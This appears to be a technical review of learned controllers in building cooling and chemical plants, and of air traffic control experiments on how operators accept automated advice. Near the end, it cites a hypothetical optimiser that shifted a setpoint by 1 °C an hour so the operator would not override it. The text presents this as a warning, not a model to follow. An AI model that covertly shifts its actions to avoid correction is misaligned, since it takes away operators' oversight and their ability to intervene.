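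- **24 limits on observations**, meaning measured results such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building. These also depend on the weather and on how the plant responds, so the software can only predict whether an action will respect them.

Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the second kind of limit, so those limits were not hard in the sense used here. They considered turning them into penalties in the reward, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be. This difficulty is a practical reason to keep limits out of the reward.

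### How BCOOLER chose an action

The software retrained its model daily and repeated the remaining steps every five minutes:

1. **Train ten neural networks** on the data collected so far. They have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Each predicts the average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited measurements will reach in that time.
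2. **Generate candidate actions.** Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The software builds them up one setting at a time and drops any that break an action limit, which leaves about 100,000. Most are close to the current settings.
3. **Predict the effects** of each candidate, and calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions.
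4. **Discard risky candidates.** For an upper limit, a candidate stays only if μ + σ is at or below it.
5. **Choose.** In 95% of steps, the software takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In the other 5%, it explores by picking at random, with a preference for candidates whose predicted energy use minus one standard deviation is low.
6. **Send the action** to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the action before passing it on.

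Step 4 treats disagreement between the networks pessimistically. It adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average, as a backoff that grows where data are scarce. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 7 °C. A candidate with an average prediction of 6.6 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C counts as 6.8 °C and stays. Another has a lower average of 6.5 °C but a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, so it counts as 7.2 °C and the software discards it.

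Some allowance of this kind is essential when software searches so many candidates. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 would make the water too warm, and the networks fail to detect only one in 1,000 of these. Fifty bad candidates then survive step 4. Warmer water usually takes less energy to produce, so one of the fifty could easily rank first in step 5. The search tends to select the actions for which the model's predictions are too favourable.

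Disagreement among the ten networks does not bound their error, because they all learn from the same data and can make similar mistakes. The backoff also changes whenever the networks are retrained, without an engineer approving the change. That is acceptable for a comfort limit but not for a hard safety limit.

### Learning without a simulator

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists accurate simulators among the conditions on which reinforcement learning's successes depend. BCOOLER had no accurate simulator and had to learn from the buildings, at about 300 data points a day.

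Past records helped less than expected. The hand-written rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so many settings varied little in the data. The first networks learned to ignore the actions and predict everything from the state of the building. Their predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues gave the networks fewer inputs and tested them against a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's setpoint rises by half a degree. They also trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much.

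The 5% of steps that were exploratory, about 14 a day, supplied some of the missing variation. Clamping a variable removes that variation again, so the optimiser can't learn the variable's effect.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER could therefore set the chiller to 47 °F and still get water at 45 °F. This saved energy, but it could also hide the sensor fault. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setpoint would produce water 2 °F over the limit until the software adjusted. Maintenance staff should therefore tell the people responsible for the optimiser before recalibrating a sensor it uses.

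### The alternating-day tests

Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with Trane's controller for three months at each site. They alternated the two daily so that both ran in roughly the same weather and on roughly the same mix of weekdays and weekends. They excluded the first two hours after each change, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted each difference by the time the plant spent in those conditions.

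BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned those rules before the test, so the savings over a typical, untuned plant could be larger. The savings might be smaller over a hot summer, because the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons and BCOOLER saved less on hot days with high loads, when the equipment runs near full capacity and BCOOLER has few choices.

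In one of the tests, the savings grew over time. By then the networks had more data, but engineers had also corrected software faults and the weather had turned cooler, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from learning. Luo and colleagues also did not have time to test which parts of the design mattered most.

### Why the limits were hard to write down

The managers of the two sites could tell whether a given situation broke a limit, but they could not list all the limits in advance because nobody had ever asked them to. People who run a plant by hand or by simple rules can leave many limits unstated because they never come near them, but an optimiser searching 100,000 combinations will reach some of those limits.

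Many limits were also more complicated than a fixed number. For example, the upper bound on one temperature was calculated from other measurements and values the manager could change, using three nested minimum and maximum operations. Mistakes in such a formula are easy to make and hard to notice.

Even correct limits could conflict. Sometimes BCOOLER produced no action because filtering had removed every candidate. The engineers then had to work out which limits were incompatible and agree with Trane on which ones the plant needed. Values chosen by managers contributed to some of these conflicts. The same could happen in a plant where each operator sets tighter bounds, unless the software checks each new bound when the operator enters it.

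Other limits were tighter than anyone had intended. In several cases, the conventional controller took actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take, and Trane agreed to relax the limits. The conventional controller also broke some of the observation limits about as often as BCOOLER did. The conventional controller's rules had never included these limits, so the comparison partly shows that the list of limits was wrong.

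If a limit protects comfort and nobody has complained, it is reasonable to relax it because the old controller often exceeded it, but that would be a poor reason to relax a pressure limit on a vessel.

Luo and colleagues also wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run, and BCOOLER's learned model chose only the other settings. To prevent frequent switching, a limit allowed each chiller to switch on or off at most once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, the software would have had to predict whether the others could handle the load for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

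### Switching BCOOLER on and off

Trane's controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The developers and Trane could also switch it off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

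The exits also helped engineers find faults. They discovered some problems with missing or implausible sensor data only by investigating why BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

### Advice at Evonik Oxeno

Chemical companies have recently reported both advisory and automatic systems. On 16 November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, which its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One use is in producing 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from similar hydrocarbons.

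Evonik Oxeno already had physical models of its processes, but they were too slow to guide a running plant. Its engineers checked these models against operating data, used them to simulate more than a million operating states, and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Unlike BCOOLER's early training data, the simulated data includes states that the plant has rarely or never been in. But any error in the physical models carries over to the AI models.

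COMPAS shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Google's operators found this arrangement tiring in 2016, so its success may depend on how often the recommendations change. The savings come partly from a smaller backoff, the margin that plants like this often keep to be sure of meeting the product specification. COMPAS looks for operating points that meet the specification with less energy. A mistake here could spoil product, which is much less serious than crossing a safety limit.

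### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has built a learned controller that moves valves directly. It uses FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi.

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports on a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura. Operators used to adjust two valves on a column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS Materials chose this column because neither PID controllers nor the plant's advanced controls had managed the task well, and it did not change the control loops that already worked.

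The project went through four stages. Engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They then reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the controller operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

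The system ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of further tests, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. By the time of Sakura's talk, the system had been in use for more than four years.

The absence of a takeover during the 35 days reflects the operators' restraint as well as the controller's performance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during that period from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who has to ask first is not really free to stop an optimiser at any time, even if the button works. The staff say operators are now comfortable with the controller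 and have learned from some of its moves.

Yokogawa's accounts also leave some doubt about how well the controller works after changes to the plant. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a maintenance shutdown. In the later account, it said that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but plant operators should not assume that they can keep a learned controller unchanged after modifying equipment.

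### Wider use since 2025

Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi energy company Aramco. Several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

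Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, adds that the learned controller runs in the same hardware as ordinary control loops and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. The controller therefore no longer depends on a separate server, but the safety trip still needs its own equipment.

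Other suppliers are moving in the same direction. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) reported that Honeywell was introducing its system for Borouge International, a plastics producer.

### What the savings figures compare

The reported savings range from 5% to 40%, but they measure different things against different baselines:

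| System | Reported saving | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control | Gamble and Gao |
| BCOOLER | 9% and 13% of energy | Alternate days, matched for weather and load | Luo and colleagues |
| COMPAS | About 6% of steam per unit of product, over 8.8% of CO₂ | Company figures from the first applications | Evonik |
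| Yokkaichi | 40% of steam | Steam previously used to hold the liquid level under manual control | Yokogawa |
| Fadhili | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Initial company figures, with the evaluation still under way | Yokogawa |

BCOOLER's figures are among the smallest but the most informative, because both controllers ran the same plant in the same months. The 40% at Yokkaichi applies only to the steam used to hold the level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, the total saving would be 10%. The company figures may well be right, but they are weaker evidence of what another plant could save.

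### Do these systems learn operators' preferences?

None of these accounts describes a system that learns the preferences of individual operators. BCOOLER minimised energy use regardless of who was on shift. At Yokkaichi, engineers used the staff's knowledge to refine the controller, but everybody used the same one. People influenced these systems mainly by setting limits, by having engineers change the software, and by deciding whether to accept advice or switch the system off. These deployments therefore provide evidence about safeguards and savings, but not about whether adapting to each operator works.

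A preference model could fit into BCOOLER at step 5, where the software would rank the remaining candidates by the operator's preferences as well as by energy use. The 59 action limits would hold as before, but the 24 predicted limits would be less secure than these. For example, an operator's preference for warmer supply water would shift the choice towards candidates just below the temperature limit, where a small prediction error is enough to cause a violation. Before adding such a model, engineers would have to decide which of the 24 are hard limits and protect those with a filter that does not depend on the learned predictions.

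## Experiments on how operators respond to automated advice

None of the deployed systems adapts to individual operators, so the evidence on whether this would help comes from experiments. The most relevant ones were in air traffic control, where controllers tell aircraft to turn, climb or descend to keep them safely apart. When two aircraft are on course to come too close together, known as a conflict, there are usually several good solutions, and controllers develop their own styles of choosing between them. One may turn an aircraft early and leave plenty of room, while another waits and lets the two pass closer together.

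Air traffic controllers have different styles, but all must respect the same minimum separation between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum taught to British trainees as 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. This minimum corresponds to a hard limit and the style to a preference. A simulator can also present the same conflict repeatedly, rotated so that the controller does not recognise it, which makes comparisons fairer than in a real plant.

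### MUFASA: advice that copied the controller

Strategic conformance is the match between how an automated system solves a problem and how a particular person would solve it. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) argues that people may reject advice because they cannot see how the software reached it or because they would have solved the problem differently.

The European research project MUFASA tested this idea without building software that could imitate a controller. Sixteen professional controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. They later faced disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that appeared to come from automation. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, found that controllers accepted their own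 solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

However, they also rejected many of their own solutions, in 61 of 256 replays (23.8%) according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. Inconsistency alone could produce this rate. If a conflict had only two solutions and a controller chose the preferred one 86% of the time, two independent choices would differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The calculation is rough because a controller may accept a solution they would not have chosen, but it suggests that operators would reject some advice even from a perfect model of their preferences.

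### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three possible explanations for why controllers reject automated advice: they might be inconsistent, they might distrust automation, or the display might not make the reasons for the advice clear enough. Each of the 14 Swedish controllers solved the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic scenarios, and received advice on it two weeks later.

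The 14 controllers' consistency depended on how the researchers described a solution. Seven consistently turned an aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned it in front, and three did each twice. But only six always turned the same aircraft. The controllers' actions also differed from their stated preferences. Seven consistently made aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, yet none of the 14 named this as their preferred solution afterwards, and four named the opposite.

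A preference model for a plant could make the same mistake by describing an operator's choices in the wrong terms. Suppose an operator runs the example reactor at 130 °C when the limit is 140 °C, and at 126 °C when a different product lowers the limit to 136 °C. The operator stays 10 °C below the limit in both cases, but the choices would seem inconsistent if the model described them only by temperature.

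To test for distrust of automation, the researchers told five experienced controllers that the advice came either from another controller or from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the supposed source did not visibly affect acceptance. They rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

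Nine trainees tested the display. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found a more detailed display easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also describes nine trainees and finds no significant effect of strategic conformance. These appear to be the same nine people, so the two papers should count as one small experiment. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

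Westin and colleagues consider inconsistency a plausible reason for the rejections in MUFASA. Another is that the researchers defined some controllers' styles wrongly, since some of the "replays" were averages of several earlier solutions rather than exact copies.

### MAHALO: personal, average and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, compared three kinds of advice:

- **Personal** advice matched the individual controller's earlier solutions.
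- **Group** advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised** advice came from a reinforcement learning program that kept aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes and ignored controllers' preferences.

Published figures for the number of participants differ. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports that 34 controllers took part. Two were excluded because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives both 35 and 36. The figure of 36 probably includes two people who completed only the first stage, in which each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers collected 1,296 solutions in that stage, which corresponds to 36 controllers.

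Four to six weeks later, the controllers handled two of the same conflicts nine times each, once for each combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest also added text that included the intended separation.

The results differed between sites and between conflicts:

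| Site and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice was therefore not always the most popular, and one reason may be that it was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they worked out the personal advice by hand from six solutions per conflict. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied. The optimised advice also differed between the sites. In Italy it came early and left less room between aircraft than most controllers' own solutions, while in Sweden it came late and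 left more.

Of the controllers' preferences, intended separation was the most clearly linked to their responses. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. The closer half generally responded more favourably. For conflict B in Italy, when the advice came with the fullest explanation, controllers in the closer half typically left the proposed separation unchanged, while those in the other half changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

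This pattern is plausible but needs confirmation. The researchers report 11 significant differences between the halves, one of them in the opposite direction. If they tested all seven measures under every condition, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance.

More explanation did not increase acceptance overall. It tended to reduce acceptance among controllers who preferred a different separation, probably because it made the difference easier to see. Lower acceptance is not a reason to remove explanations. If a display shows operator A when a recommendation would bring the reactor within 3 °C of its limit, A may reject such recommendations more often, but for a good reason. Whether operators understand the advice is therefore a better measure of an explanation than how often they accept it.

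### What MAHALO suggests for a preference model

The separation an air traffic controller adds to the minimum is much like the margin an operator keeps from a plant limit. Westin and colleagues suggest making this added separation adjustable in a system that otherwise optimises. Making the operator's margin adjustable would also be a sensible first step in a plant, because the optimiser would have to learn only one number per operator for each important limit.

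The results also give some reason to rely on a crew's average preferences only until an operator has answered enough questions. In Sweden, controllers agreed with the group advice least in conflict A but liked it in conflict B. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that shaping advice to the group's preferences brings no added benefit.

Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that imitating individual controllers could make the whole system perform worse. They recommend optimising first, then adapting the solution to the individual where this is feasible and appropriate. If the automation goes against a controller's preferences, it should be able to explain why its solution is better.

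### Faster reactions and less awareness in a control room

Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant are closer to process control, although the advice did not adapt to individual operators. They tested what happens to operators' situation awareness, their knowledge of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will probably do next.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, recruited 48 volunteers, mostly students. All had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms, and 25 also had AI support. A probabilistic model of the plant detected faults, predicted the next ten minutes and recommended actions. When an action needed an exact setting, a reinforcement learning program suggested one, but the screen showed it only if it was within the model's recommended range. For one fault, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h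 and the learning program suggested 5.6.

Each participant dealt with three faults. The table shows average times in seconds until the first action and until the main corrective action.

| Fault | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Correction, without AI | Correction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
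| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Participants with AI support were faster on average every time. The difference in first-action times was statistically significant for the first two faults, and the difference in correction times only for the second. The third fault, the most complicated, required participants to call a supervisor and control the reactor temperature while somebody repaired the fault on site.

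The support did not significantly reduce the overall workload score. Of the score's six components, only frustration was clearly lower. Heart rates were also lower with support, but the evidence was borderline.

When researchers questioned participants about their situation awareness during a fault, those with AI support scored lower on monitoring and intervention than those without it. But when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly. Those with AI support may not have noticed that they were following the plant less closely. An operator's own impression is therefore a poor test of whether an optimiser has reduced their awareness.

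Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same experiment in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. In their summary they report that situation awareness increased with AI support, but their comparison of the groups shows a decrease, as the first analysis did. They also found fewer alarms and more accurate control actions with AI support, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had rated overall performance higher with AI support, while Abbas and colleagues rated it higher without. The evidence is therefore stronger for faster reactions than for any improvement in the outcome.

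Eye tracking suggests that the support affected participants' awareness. During critical alarms, participants who had it looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures, and opened fewer of the detailed plant displays. During the third fault, when many alarms came at once, they found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the recommended values precisely. This is a concern because operators often need help most in such situations.

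Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the support and checked too little for themselves. They recommend using such support mainly when there is no time to work through the normal procedures. The experiment could not show how often people would follow bad advice, because the researchers treated the recommended values as optimal.

These results matter when engineers decide how much credit to give an operator's alarm response as a protection layer. If an optimiser makes operators monitor the plant less closely, they may take longer to notice an alarm or diagnose its cause. Engineers should repeat the operators' alarm response drills after installing an optimiser, and include cases in which the optimiser has failed.

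### Several plans instead of one

One way to keep operators involved is to offer them a choice, as GridOptions does at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster write in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that renewable energy has made overloads more frequent and safety margins narrower, and that operators have to follow more information from several systems. GridOptions suggests ways to reconnect lines within substations so that power takes a different route.

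Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that GridOptions searches for plans that are good and different from each other. Otherwise, the operator might have to choose among five versions of the same plan.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. The tool covered only eight substations and was fast enough only for day-ahead planning. The reduction shows that the plans are useful, but it doesn't show that operators choose better with several plans than with a single recommendation.

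A choice between several plans also gives an optimiser that learns preferences more information than a yes or no. An operator who picks one of four plans has ranked it above the other three, which gives the preference model three comparisons. But these aren't independent, and they mean little if the operator looked only at the first plan on the list, so the software should vary the order.

### When advice is safe only by luck

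Carvell and colleagues also tested whether two programs could control simulated air traffic to the standard expected of trainees. They put the programs through the exercises that the British air traffic company NATS uses to examine its trainees. One program, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes. Instructors watched and graded three half-hour runs of each, and an assessor made the final judgement.

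Falcon and Hawk both failed on safety in the first round, in January 2025, although Falcon always kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. By August 2025, an improved Hawk passed on controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring airspace but still failed on safety. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, even though it had kept the aircraft apart throughout.

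The instructors were applying a stricter rule than the minimum separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for example because the radio fails. A predictive safety filter applies the same principle by requiring a safe backup plan. Without such a check, an optimiser that has never crossed a limit may have stayed within it only by chance.

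Operators' preferences about style are harder to specify than safety limits. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers expect tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, which are extremely difficult to express in an objective function. Optimised routes can satisfy every constraint and still look erratic, which reduces trust. Their program, Mallard, chooses from a ranked list of standard manoeuvres and simulates each one before using it, including the effects of a 15-minute radio failure.

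Controllers who reviewed example scenarios found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, though this feedback is only preliminary. Like an optimiser that adjusts an operating recipe, Mallard makes choices that people can recognise and discuss. Kent and colleagues propose asking controllers which manoeuvre they would have preferred.

### Acceptance and safety

None of these experiments shows that people made better or safer decisions because they accepted more advice. In MUFASA, both kinds of advice were workable, so accepting either was never a serious mistake. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conformance does not indicate how good a decision is, and that copying people will sometimes reproduce their errors. They also cite an experiment in which one group of students agreed with a diagnostic aid in most trials, although it was wrong in 20% of them.

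Personalisation could even make bad advice harder to spot. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that operators accept 70% of the good ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If advice in a familiar style raises these shares to 85% and 60%, the results are:

| | Good advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Personalised advice | 76.5 | 6 | 82.5 |

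In this invented example, total acceptance rises by a quarter while the number of wrong recommendations that operators follow doubles, so total acceptance is misleading. A safety filter on the operator's entries would still block any that could cross a hard limit, but it would not block advice that wastes energy or damages a pump that the optimiser has no information about.

Process plants also differ from air traffic control in ways that could change the effect of personalised advice. A controller has to resolve each conflict within minutes and soon sees the result, but a new reactor setpoint may take hours to show its full effect. Plant operators can also ignore advice more easily because they can often leave the plant as it is, whereas a controller who rejects a solution has to find another.

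Westin and colleagues note that personalised automation could also make shift handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the previous one was doing. This is at least as important in a plant, where each operator inherits the last one's temperatures, stocks and half-finished changes. The optimiser should therefore add the preferences it has been following to the handover notes.

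Westin and colleagues also suggest that automation start with advice close to the individual's style and move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This could help operators discover that a plant runs well in ways they had not tried. But an optimiser that makes this shift without telling them resembles the one that raised operator A's temperature by 1 °C an hour to avoid an override. It would be better to show the operator the old and new settings, explain the benefit and ask before each change.

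A plant could test personalised advice during its regular simulator training. Each operator would receive personal, crew-average and optimised advice on the same situations, without knowing which was which. Some recommendations should be deliberately wrong, for example because a simulated thermometer reads 3 °C too low. Besides acceptance, the researchers should record the cost of running the plant, its distance from the limits and the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject. During each run, they should also ask operators about the state of the plant, since the formaldehyde experiment suggests that questions asked afterwards can miss a loss of awareness. They would need more than the six examples per situation that MAHALO had, or the personal advice might again fail to represent the operator.
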